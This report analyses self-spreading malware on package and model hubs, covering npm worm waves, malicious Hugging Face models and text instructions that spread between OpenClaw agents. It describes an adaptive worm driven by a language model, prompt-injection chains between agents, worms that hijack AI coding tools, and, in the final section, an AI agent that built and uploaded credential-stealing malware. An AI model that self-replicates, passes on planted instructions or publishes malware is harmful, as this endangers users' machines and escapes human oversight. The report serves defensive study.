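# Self-propagating agents on open model and code hubs: how they spread, persist and compete, and what limits them

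## What open hubs are and what can spread on them

An open hub is a public service where people publish software packages, AI models, datasets or instructions for AI agents, and anyone may download them. Programmers routinely download packages, which are units of reusable code written by strangers, for tasks such as reading a date or sending a web request. AI agents now download from hubs too. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a command line or a browser. Harmful items spread through hubs the same way useful ones do, and some also copy themselves. A worm is a program or text that copies itself to new hosts without a person directing each copy. A self-propagating agent copies itself, or the instructions that control it, in the same way. A host is whatever carries the infection, which may be a package, a publisher's account,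 a computer or an agent.

### Who may publish

npm, the main hub for JavaScript, belongs to GitHub. npm asks a new user for a username, an email address and a password. To publish a package, the user then needs either a second factor, such as a code from a phone, or a token set to skip that step, according to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. PyPI, the Python Package Index, plays the same role for Python and is open to anyone who registers.

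GitHub stores source code in repositories, folders that keep a history of every change. It also runs GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Many projects use this service to release their packages on npm or PyPI. Automated releases need credentials, so GitHub Actions holds many that give access to other hubs.

Hugging Face does for AI models roughly what GitHub does for code. It counts over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small apps on its hub. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, by the research group EleutherAI, notes that anyone can upload. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without asking the developer.

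ClawHub is the newest of the five. It serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as able to read files, operate a browser and send messages on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. ClawHub distributes skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, that each give the agent a new ability. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with a GitHub account of a certain age can upload skills, and automated checks run on what they publish. Another page of OpenClaw's documentation gives the minimum age as one week.

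### What an install brings in, and when it runs

When a user installs an npm package, npm also installs "any packages that it depends on", along with those packages' own dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) resolved the full dependency trees of 50 popular projects on each of ten hubs. The npm projects had an average of 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 indirect ones, compared with 4.2 and 6.1 for the PyPI projects. The npm count is somewhat high because it includes tools that a package's developers need but its ordinary users never install.

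Most projects accept a range of versions of each dependency, so a fresh install can pick up a release published that morning. A lock file prevents this by recording exact versions, and npm follows the lock file where one exists. Without one, a bad release can reach projects whose developers never chose it. Few of them would have caught it anyway. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites research in which developers judged dependencies by reputation and did not review the code. It argues that coding agents make this worse, because no person is involved when an agent sets up a project by itself.

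A downloaded file does not run until a program executes its contents, and the point at which this happens differs from hub to hub.

On npm that point used to come during installation, when every dependency, direct or indirect, could run a script on the user's machine by default. In March 2026, *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) criticized this default because very few packages needed it. Version 12 of the npm program, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the project allows them (GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026), so older descriptions of npm attacks assume the old default. Some people still use older versions of npm, though, and a package's code still runs when a program that uses the package starts.

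PyPI offers packages in two formats. A wheel is a ready-built archive whose files the installer copies into place. A source distribution must first be built on the user's machine, with whatever build program the package specifies. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* explains that pip, the standard installer, uses the source distribution when it finds no suitable wheel, so some PyPI installs run a stranger's code during installation.

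Just loading a model file can run code, even though the file looks like a long list of numbers. A file in pickle, for years the usual format for model weights in the PyTorch library, is in effect a small program that rebuilds the data step by step, and those steps can include arbitrary commands. Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious contents, but its *Pickle Scanning* warns that the scan "is not 100% foolproof". A newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and a short header, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes it as having no executable content.

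Skills blur the distinction between data and program almost completely, because the agent acts on the text itself. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the format separates instructions from information. A user approves a skill once and the approval persists. Any scripts in the skill's folder may run with the user's own permissions, though some agent products confine them to a sandbox.

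### Publishing tokens

A publishing token is a secret key that lets a person or an automated process release new versions on a hub. Tokens exist because a build server cannot confirm a login on a phone. They also allow an infection caught from a hub to spread further through it, because a computer that installs packages very often holds a token that can publish them.

The damage a stolen token can do depends on what it gives access to. A PyPI token covers either every project in an account or a single one (Python Software Foundation, 2020). An npm token can cover up to 50 packages or scopes (named groups of packages), but never carries more rights than its owner has, according to npm's *About access tokens*. The owner can set it to bypass two-factor authentication. Until August 2026, a thief with such a token could also create more tokens and add a new maintainer to a package, so cancelling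 the stolen token did not necessarily end the thief's access. Those actions now require a person to complete two-factor authentication, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Publishing does not yet require this, but npm plans to end direct publishing by token in January 2027. After that, a token will only be able to submit a version for a maintainer to approve.

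Hugging Face offers read, write and fine-grained tokens, and an owner can limit a fine-grained token to a single model. Anyone who finds a leaked token can report it, and according to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, it then stops working everywhere at once.

### Four kinds of harmful item

Large incidents on hubs often involve no worm, though people tend to call them all worms. In early 2026, an attacker published a compromised release of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. The release installed a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. The trojan reached many machines because many machines install axios, and it did not publish itself anywhere else. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an attack can reach a whole population through common distribution, without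 copying itself from victim to victim. Once the hub withdraws such an item, new infections from it mostly stop.

A code worm creates new sources of infection as it spreads. Shai-Hulud, the best-known example on npm, steals publishing credentials and uses them to put itself into more packages. In one wave, it took secrets from GitHub Actions and compromised dozens of packages from AntV, a family of charting libraries, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. Every copy tries the same fixed steps, so a defender who blocks those steps blocks all the copies.

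A text instruction can spread between agents without any program of its own if it leads each agent that reads it to store it and pass it on. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed on a closed testbed that a single message could start such a chain among OpenClaw agents. The victim's language model carries out the instruction, and the victim's owner pays for the computation.

An agent that copies itself and reasons about each new target either brings its own model or finds one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm at the University of Toronto and released it on an isolated test network, as they describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It ran an open-weight model on the machines it captured and made a separate plan for each machine it met. They call this "generated logic", unlike the "encoded logic" of older worms. Fixing one flaw stops an encoded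 worm that relies on it, but a generated worm may just look for another flaw. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests or close accounts, which might slow an instruction spreading among its customers' agents, but no supplier can do this to a worm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

Real attacks can mix these. A skill may contain both a script and an instruction to recommend the skill to other agents.

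### The quantities that describe an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a few quantities that also apply to worms. A contact is any event in which an infected host could pass the infection on, such as someone installing a package, an agent reading a message, or a machine becoming reachable over a network. Each contact has some chance of passing the infection on. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, but they allowed follow-up messages within a trial, so the figure measures success over a whole encounter and would overstate the chance for a single message.

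The removal rate is the share of infections that defenders clear in a given period. It determines how long an infection lasts, and therefore how many contacts it makes.

Together these give the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes while nearly all hosts are still uninfected. As an invented example, suppose an infected account reaches 40 others a day, one contact in a hundred succeeds, and defenders clear a fifth of infections each day. An infection then lasts five days on average and causes 40 × 0.01 × 5 = 2 new ones, so the outbreak grows. If defenders clear half of the infections each day, an infection lasts two days on average, the reproduction number drops to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks.

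The remaining quantity is reinfection. A cleaned package can be infected again if the attacker still holds a valid token for it, and a cleaned computer can reinstall the same bad version, whereas people who recover from measles are immune. In epidemic models that allow reinfection, unlike those with immunity, an infection can persist indefinitely at a steady level.

### What counts as a host

These numbers are meaningful only if the reader knows what is being counted. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites an older finding that an average npm install involves trusting 79 outside packages but only 39 maintainers, so the same install has 79 points of entry if one counts packages and 39 if one counts maintainers. In June 2026 attackers compromised packages of Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. The attack affected 57 packages and involved more than 286 malicious versions, according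 to blog.stephane-robert.info. Li and colleagues report one campaign on a skill marketplace as at least 1,184 skills and another as more than 1.7 million installations, so those two figures don't show which campaign was larger.

*PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages on PyPI and found an average of 129.6 indirect dependencies each, about twenty times Arafat's figure. The two studies used different samples and also counted differently. *PyPitfall* counted a package every time it appeared in a dependency tree, while Arafat counted it once.

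The choice of unit also changes the reproduction number. If a worm captures an account with 50 packages, and this leads to the capture of two more accounts with one package each, the reproduction number is 2 when counted by account. It is only 0.04 when counted by package, so the worm seems to be dying out. Removal rates also depend on the unit. A hub can delete a bad version within hours while the computers that installed it stay infected for weeks, so removal looks fast when counted by package and slow when counted by machine.

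Once the unit is settled, we still have to define what counts as infected. On average, the Toronto worm gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines on its test network but copied itself to only 20.4, and the lower figure is the right one for measuring spread. Zhang and colleagues' stricter test for agents requires the instruction to survive a restart, run again afterwards and be passed on to others.

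Treating different kinds of hosts as one group can hide an outbreak. Matsuoka gives a made-up example with two classes of agent. The infection's reproduction number within each class is below one, so it would die out if it couldn't spread between them. Because each class also infects the other, the combined reproduction number is 1.092, and the infection spreads. Isolating the agents from outside input and limiting what they store lowers the combined number to 0.381.

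### Why hubs suit this kind of analysis

The simplest epidemic equations assume that any host can meet any other. This is a poor assumption for computers in general, because of firewalls and private networks, but it is more accurate on a hub, where any publisher's package is available to every user. Contacts are still very uneven. *PyPitfall* found setuptools, a standard packaging tool, 7.3 million times in PyPI's dependency trees, while most packages have hardly any dependents. An average contact rate will therefore underestimate how far a worm spreads once it reaches one of the few packages that nearly everyone installs.

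Hubs also log when each version appeared and, in many cases, how often people downloaded it. Researchers can use these logs to reconstruct the timeline of an outbreak, which they would have to guess at for a worm moving between private machines.

A hub also has an operator who can act on every copy it holds. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, ClawHub's moderators can ban an account, and a skill they hide or block can disappear from search and installation for everyone. The Toronto worm moved directly from machine to machine and had no such operator. Guan and colleagues stress that its reasoning was spread over the machines it had captured, with no single point whose removal would stop it. However, a hub's operator controls only the hub, so deleting a package there does not affect copies that people have already installed.

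## Package worms that spread through stolen publishing rights

Nearly all the worms that researchers have found on npm since 2025 spread in the same way. A developer or an automated build server installs a poisoned package, which starts a hidden program that searches the machine for publishing tokens and other secrets. The program finds out which packages each token can publish, adds a copy of itself to them and releases them as new versions. The cycle repeats when other people install those versions. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, points out that the attacker only has to gain initial access, because the rest is automatic.

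Victims rarely notice, because the infected package keeps working. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed a package carrying the worm ChainDrop. They found the original code intact, with two extra files and one changed setting, and the package installed without an error. Another worm, CanisterWorm, kept each package's original description page when it published a new version, according to the security company Aikido. Several of these worms were discovered only because security companies monitor new releases on npm.

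The worm spreads from packages to machines and from machines back to packages. It can't spread further from a machine with no publishing token, but it still steals the owner's passwords and keys. If a machine has a token for all of a company's packages, the worm can infect dozens of them within minutes. Unless noted otherwise, the outbreak sizes below count each package once, even if several of its versions were malicious.

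### From Shai-Hulud to Mini Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025 and spread to over 180 packages. A second wave in November reached 796 packages with a combined total of over 20 million weekly downloads. The attackers got in through package maintainers' accounts, and the worm then posted the secrets it stole to the victims' own GitHub repositories. While the worm was still spreading, IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reported that it had hit more than 19,000 repositories.

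SANDWORM_MODE followed in February 2026. The security company Socket found it in at least 19 packages from two publisher names, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. Its authors started the spread by publishing packages with names similar to popular tools, which people could install by mistake, rather than by using a stolen account. Socket could not tell whether the worm was a direct descendant of Shai-Hulud or a copycat, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). SC Media reported that a related item from the same authors contained comments openly describing its malicious purpose, so the worm may not have been ready for release.

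On March 20, 2026, Aikido noticed that dozens of packages from several organizations were receiving unauthorized updates with the same hidden code, a worm called CanisterWorm. A report by the security company Mend, *CanisterWorm*, attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. On Linux machines, the worm installed a backdoor that survived restarts and received commands from a server on a decentralized network. Another worm, CanisterSprawl, followed in April.

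Two smaller outbreaks came in late April. On April 22, attackers published a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line password manager, and it stayed available for 93 minutes. A week later, four SAP developer-tool packages with about 570,000 combined weekly downloads carried closely related code. This second outbreak became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. Unit 42 found enough shared code to conclude that the two outbreaks had the same authors or reused the same tools.

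Within six minutes on May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 169 infected npm packages, including the official client of the AI company Mistral and dozens of packages from the automation company UiPath. On May 19, an attacker used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, mostly AntV charting libraries, in about an hour.

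Between those two waves, on the evening of May 12, someone put the worm's complete source code on GitHub. The repositories were up only briefly, but others could now reuse the code, so a resemblance to Shai-Hulud no longer showed who was behind an attack. On June 1, at least 32 packages from Red Hat carried Miasma, a worm derived from the published code. Two days later Miasma reached another 57 packages, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*. On the same day, JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) described a separate worm, written in a different programming language and aimed especially at cryptocurrency developers. Antipov's *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* (2026) reported that in July the security company CrowdStrike found an npm worm that could destroy files on developers' systems.

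### ChainDrop

ChainDrop has the most precise public timeline of these cases. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reconstructs the morning of August 4, 2026, almost minute by minute. The attack began with keyv, a small data-storage library with over 150 million weekly downloads.

The preparation took much longer. Unit 42 found that the attackers had registered three web domains on May 22. On May 25 they set up a record on the Ethereum blockchain that each copy of the worm would read to find out where to send stolen data. By August they controlled the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, probably through a stolen token or a hijacked login session.

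| Time on August 4 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker makes the first malicious commit, a recorded change to source code, in the keyv repository. |
| 09:35 | The project's own automated release process publishes the poisoned keyv on npm. |
| 09:38 | The worm publishes its first package belonging to someone else. |
| 10:09 to 10:14 | Nine more poisoned packages by keyv's maintainer appear. |
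| 10:17 | The first public warning appears on GitHub and already calls the attack a worm. |
| 10:28 | The last of the maintainer's 11 poisoned packages appears. |
| 10:39 | npm begins removing malicious versions. In the same minute, the worm reaches two groups of packages in which it will infect 152. |
| About 11:15 | keyv's latest version on npm is a clean one again. |
| 13:20 | StepSecurity's count stands at 444 packages and 2,212 versions. |
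| 18:10 | All 11 of the maintainer's packages are back to safe versions, but at least two other packages still offer a malicious version as their latest. |

The worm's first package from another publisher appeared only three minutes after the release of keyv. An automated build that installed keyv in that interval would have been enough to spread the worm between publishers, though the timing alone does not prove that this happened.

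npm began removing malicious versions 97 minutes after the first commit. That is quick for a response that depends on people noticing and reporting a problem, but it came too late to stop the spread. Of the 444 packages, 11 came from the original attack and the worm infected the other 433. Going by Likhith's timeline, the worm reached about 370 of those 433 at or after 10:39. By then it no longer needed keyv, because it had tokens from other victims and was publishing from their accounts.

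Six scopes, npm's named groups of packages, contained 385 of the 433 packages. The largest, which belonged to the software company ServiceTitan, had 141. Likhith counted somewhat more than a dozen affected organizations. ChainDrop was therefore one of the largest npm worms up to then by number of packages, but fairly small by number of organizations. To reach that many packages, it needed only a few tokens with very broad access.

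Unit 42 found that ChainDrop posted some stolen GitHub tokens publicly, in a form that other copies of the worm could find and use. A copy on a machine with no useful tokens could therefore keep spreading with tokens stolen elsewhere.

Much less is known about how many machines ChainDrop infected. Unit 42 saw it run in ten environments and found 453 public repositories, across five GitHub accounts, that matched its way of storing stolen data. These figures cover only what one company observed, so the real numbers are probably higher. After the morning's spread, the attackers registered a new domain at 15:15 and redirected every copy of the worm to it with a single change to the blockchain record. Within about 19 hours of the new domain going live, Unit 42 had seen traffic between it and victims on four continents.

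ChainDrop started through an install script. npm version 12, which was a month old, blocks these scripts by default, so the size of the outbreak suggests that many developers and build servers were still using older versions.

### Why the counts differ

Companies disagree widely about the size of ChainDrop. Microsoft reported more than 400 packages, which is consistent with StepSecurity's 444, but SafeDep verified only 353 malicious versions across 79 package names. The day after the attack, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported a count by Aikido about three times StepSecurity's.

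StepSecurity and SafeDep disagree mainly about how many packages the worm reached. Their averages are close, at 5.0 versions per package for StepSecurity and 4.5 for SafeDep, even though the worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages. StepSecurity listed everything its monitoring had flagged by 13:20 and warned that the list was probably incomplete, while SafeDep counted only what it had verified. Verification gets harder as an outbreak goes on, because once npm deletes a malicious version, researchers who have not saved a copy can no longer download it.

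Totals also depend on when someone counted. IT Pro reported just over 700 packages in the November 2025 wave, which ended at 796. Aikido published its figure for ChainDrop a day after StepSecurity did, though that delay may not explain a threefold difference. Companies' totals are much closer when they count at about the same time and by similar rules. For the wave of May 11, Unit 42 documented 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages, and SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* found 404 across just over 170 packages, two of them on PyPI.

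Some differences come from imprecise labels. IT Pro reports that the September 2025 wave affected 180 repositories, but the usual figure is over 180 packages. SafeDep's totals for Miasma on June 3 were 57 packages and more than 286 versions. The same totals appear on blog.stephane-robert.info for the compromise of Mastra, so the two accounts may well describe the same releases under different names, in which case adding them together would count the outbreak twice.

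Download figures are even less reliable as a measure of harm. Likhith puts the combined weekly downloads of the three most popular ChainDrop packages at over 450 million, but ESLint, a widely used code checker, depends on at least two of them, so installing ESLint once can count as more than one download. The poisoned version of keyv was available for only about 100 minutes. At a steady rate, people would have downloaded keyv about 1.5 million times in that time, counting all versions. Most of those downloads were probably of older, clean versions, because the poisoned release was numbered 6.0.0 and the version ranges npm projects normally use exclude updates that change the first number. The poisoned releases of the other two packages were minor updates, which those ranges allow.

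### September to November 2026

Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases in the second week of September. Aikido had last seen the program 111 days earlier, probably during the AntV wave in May. So the code could still get onto npm almost four months after researchers had analyzed it.

On September 23, a new worm appeared on npm and PyPI at once, in two MemTensor packages: a plugin for the OpenClaw agent and a Python library. The worm ran when someone launched OpenClaw with the plugin or used the library in a program, not during installation, so blocking install scripts did not stop it. According to *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), the attackers had altered MemTensor's automated release process so that it leaked the publishing tokens for both hubs.

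The program was designed as a worm and contained everything it needed to republish other packages, but as of September 28 there was no public evidence that it had spread beyond those two. By then the malicious versions were gone from both hubs.

On October 21 and 22, SafeDep reported that someone was publishing npm packages with names ending in "testmetest", which seemed to be a trial run without real victims. A few days later, JFrog found 42 GitHub repositories that had been prepared for the campaign and belonged to 11 legitimate owners. According to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), the first hijacked accounts dated from July, and a script had modified many repositories at once in late September. The campaign looked small on npm, where only 15 of its 25 packages had malicious versions, because most of the damage was on GitHub. The number of affected developers is still unknown.

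Trent also lists a compromise of Tensorlake, reported in October, as an example of the same cycle. On November 6, *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) described a descendant of Shai-Hulud in a gem, Ruby's equivalent of an npm package. The malware steals credentials during installation, tampers with AI coding tools and can delete the victim's files if the owner of a stolen GitHub token cancels it.

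### What changed between the waves

The worms gradually moved beyond npm. SafeDep called the attack of May 11 the first campaign to cover both npm and PyPI. The MemTensor worm could publish on both hubs from a single program. The attackers behind the Bitwarden release also placed their malicious code in Docker Hub, which distributes ready-made software environments, and in extensions for the code editor VS Code. Worms can expand this way because developers often keep keys for several hubs on the same machine. ChainDrop, for example, republished itself only on npm but also took credentials for PyPI and RubyGems. An operator who removes a worm from one hub cannot control how the stolen keys are used on another.

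Package worms first targeted AI coding tools, then also began posing as them. SANDWORM_MODE stole keys for nine language model providers and changed the settings of AI assistants to connect them to tools the attackers controlled. The April wave against SAP took configuration files belonging to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and labeled its own changes to victims' repositories as Claude's work. Such labels can disguise an attack because agents now make so many routine changes to code.

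Later worms used coding tools to spread. Some of these tools read a project's settings, which can include commands to run when a session starts. On June 3, in a second line of attack, the attackers behind Miasma bypassed npm and changed GitHub repositories so that any of five developer tools would start the worm. ChainDrop's attacker made a similar change to the keyv repository two minutes after the first malicious commit. The testmetest worm could start through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.

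This adds a third kind of host, because a developer can now catch the worm by copying a repository and opening it, without installing any package. Some tools may first ask whether the user trusts the project, depending on their settings. In most of these cases, the tool runs the command automatically, like any other startup command. A language model takes no part in the decision, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive one. Cursor is a partial exception because testmetest also added a project rule there, which is text for the model to follow.

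The largest change is in who publishes the packages. In the early waves, attackers took over a maintainer's account and released packages directly, and the AntV attacker still did so in May. But many projects no longer keep a long-lived publishing token. Under trusted publishing, npm gives a project's automated release process on GitHub a short-lived credential to publish with. This leaves less for a thief to steal, but the right to publish now depends on who controls the repository and the release process.

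The TanStack attackers started without a stolen credential. They exploited weaknesses in the project's automated build setup to get their own code into the release process, then took the short-lived credential as it was issued. The keyv attacker needed only the maintainer's GitHub account, which they used to change a release script so that npm would offer the poisoned version as the latest. The project's own automated process then built and published it. In both cases, the malicious versions carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source code and build process that produced a package.

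Most of the spread still relied on stolen credentials. In ChainDrop, the first 11 packages went out through trusted publishing, and the worm released the other 433 with credentials stolen from its victims. npm plans to end direct publishing by token in January 2027 to address this second stage. If each release had needed a person's approval, the worm could not have spread through hundreds of packages in a morning without help.

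### Fixed programs, with one dormant exception

Each of these worms follows rules that its authors wrote in advance, which Guan and colleagues call encoded logic, rather than reasoning as an agent would. ChainDrop, for example, checks the language of the computer it has reached and stops if it is Russian. It also contains a separate routine for one software project, though Unit 42 never saw that routine run. In the version that Unit 42 examined, one of the two ways of starting through a developer tool failed because the worm looked for a file in a folder where it had never put one. Every copy of that version would have repeated the mistake, whereas an agent might have noticed the failure and tried something else.

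ChainDrop spread quickly using only fixed rules, infecting over 400 packages in under four hours. People adapted the worms by changing the code between waves, and after May 12 they could build on a published version. People can also change a worm during an outbreak, because ChainDrop's server can send new code to each infected machine. It sent none when Unit 42 tested it.

SANDWORM_MODE contains the one documented step toward a worm that uses a language model. SC Media reported that Socket found a component meant to rewrite the worm's code with Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on the user's machine. The component was switched off in every sample Socket saw. If it had worked, copies of the worm would have looked different from one another, but fixed rules would still have determined what they stole and where they spread.

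## Malicious models and datasets, and the agents that have uploaded them

AI models, like packages, can run their author's code on a user's machine. Attackers have used malicious models on Hugging Face to steal credentials and take control of machines. In November 2026, an AI agent also built and uploaded some. In this section, the host is a repository on the hub, which usually holds one model or dataset.

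### How a model can run code

A model is mostly weights, the numbers it learned during training, plus a description of the calculations that use them. Numbers alone can't harm a computer, but a repository can also contain other things, such as code.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues found in *Models Are Codes* (2024) that pickle-based formats, whose files can run commands as they load, still made up over 55% of the model formats on Hugging Face in July 2024. Some other formats allow code in the description of the model. For example, Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets an author write one of the model's steps in Python. Zhao and colleagues rated Keras and TensorFlow formats as only partly vulnerable because an attacker faces more obstacles there than with pickle.

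Code can also be in a separate file. When a model has a new design, its author can add Python files that tell the loading software how to build it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the user agrees to run code from the repository. Some datasets came with a similar loading script, which the software ran by default in 2024, though Hugging Face was planning to ask for the user's consent first.

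Formats that hold only numbers, such as safetensors, keep code out of the weights file. This helps a great deal, because 76 of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found used pickle or a closely related format. These formats don't protect users from Python files stored next to the weights, or from a description page with instructions to run a script.

The loading software itself can have flaws that a specially made file may exploit. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes such flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library meant as a safer alternative to pickle.

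File formats rated as safe may still carry malicious models. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues rated the array formats of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, as safe, but *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reported four malicious models in those formats. A NumPy file can contain pickled objects as well as plain numbers, although NumPy loads the objects only if the user allows it.

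### How common malicious models are

The first large census is now more than two years old. Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face owned by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They listed 760,999 models in July 2024 and could open 705,991 of them, of which 133,058 were empty. MalHug found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800 of those it could open and one in 6,300 of those that weren't empty.

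The same team checked 176,386 datasets and found nine malicious loading scripts. Only 6,578 of the datasets had a loading script, so about one script in 730 was malicious. One of the nine stole saved passwords from the Chrome browser.

The later censuses each cover a smaller part of the hub, which *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found had grown to 1,699,968 models. The scanner in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models, and its developers confirmed all 23 by hand. Ali and Case ran each model in an isolated environment and recorded what it did to the system. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and none among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs. They continued checking Hugging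 Face until August 19.

| Census | Models examined on Hugging Face | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026 | 77,974 (PyTorch and Keras only) | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, to August 19, 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

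The censuses differ too much for the last column to show that attacks have risen, or that malicious models are three or four times as common as in 2024. MalHug examined nearly everything then on the hub, including models that had been there for years, but could not count anything Hugging Face had already deleted. Ali and Case looked at new uploads, usually within days or weeks. The scanners also work differently, and all of them miss some cases. In a sample of 10,000 models, for example, several other scanners and a manual check found eight malicious models, of which Ali and Case's tool had caught five.

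### Test uploads and real attacks

The larger problem with these counts is that most of the models probably never threatened anyone. Ali and Case classed only two of their first 41 models as real malware. At least 31 of the 41 had "bypass" or "poc" ("proof of concept") in their names, and one account had uploaded nine of those. The uploaders were apparently testing what the hub's scanners would detect. When Ali and Case found the 41 models, 35 had no downloads. The most downloaded, with 192, also had "poc" in its name.

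Some researchers get permission before uploading test files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that Hugging Face gave explicit permission before its test files were uploaded. Other researchers upload without asking, and their files end up in collections of malware. Ali and Case tested their tool on 84 malicious model files that another team had assembled. Sixteen of these only printed text, and four wrote a file to a harmless location.

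The 105 models from the second period also included two real attacks. That makes four in about 329,000 models, or roughly one in 80,000. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or double that, but it is still far below the one in 2,000 or 3,000 that the raw counts give. The 91 models from 2024 also include proofs of concept. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* counted models that ran system commands or gave an outsider remote control, and a researcher's demonstration could do either.

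One of the four real attacks looked like a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The file was about 10 kilobytes, while a real model of that kind would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. Loading the file gave an outsider control of the machine. It was up for three days and was downloaded 108 times before Ali and Case found it. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days.

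Another of the four had 126 downloads when Ali and Case caught it, within an hour of its upload. That is surprisingly many for an unknown model from an unknown account. Automated programs that copy or scan new uploads may account for much of the total, in which case we can't infer much about the number of victims from a download count of this size.

The line between a test and an attack is not always clear. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues found ten models from one account with a "for research use" label and a warning not to download them. The team treated them as dangerous because they connected to outside servers in several countries in a way that let those servers control the machine. One of Ali and Case's two real attacks from the spring may have been a test, since its name contained the word "test" and it had no downloads, but it did collect information about the machine and send it to outside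 addresses. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, yet the hub still hosted it in September 2026, along with 28 others of the 41.

Harmless test uploads have few direct victims, if any, but they leave working examples in public, and attackers reuse code. One malicious model that Zhao and colleagues studied closely resembled an earlier one that JFrog had reported. The account that uploaded the earlier model no longer existed.

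### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information from text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By May 7 an imitation of it topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. The AI security company HiddenLayer found malware in the imitation and analyzed it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

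The attackers copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including a link to the real documentation, but changed one part to tell users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without an error message. The format of the weights made no difference, because users started the malware themselves by following the instructions.

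Before Hugging Face disabled the repository, it had reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. That would average almost four downloads a second. HiddenLayer calls the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". It reports that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. It gives no similar breakdown for the downloads, but someone who faked the likes to make the repository look popular would have had the same reason to fake the downloads.

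The download count, even if correct, would not give the number of infected machines, because only Windows users who ran the script were at risk and some downloads may have come from automated programs. HiddenLayer gives no estimate of victims. The first place in the trending list is better established than the download count and probably more important, since real users look there for new models.

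The attackers had other repositories too. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account that had uploaded six repositories on April 24, all containing nearly the same script. Most of the repository names included the name of a well-known model, such as DeepSeek or Qwen. HiddenLayer also traced some of the attackers' infrastructure to an earlier malware campaign on npm and thinks the two may be connected.

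Attackers can use Hugging Face without anyone loading a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious npm package whose operator first used the hub to distribute malware. Later versions of the package also stored stolen data in private datasets there. Traffic to Hugging Face may not stand out at a company that works with AI models every day.

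### Agents that publish

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The files contained a credential-stealing program. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

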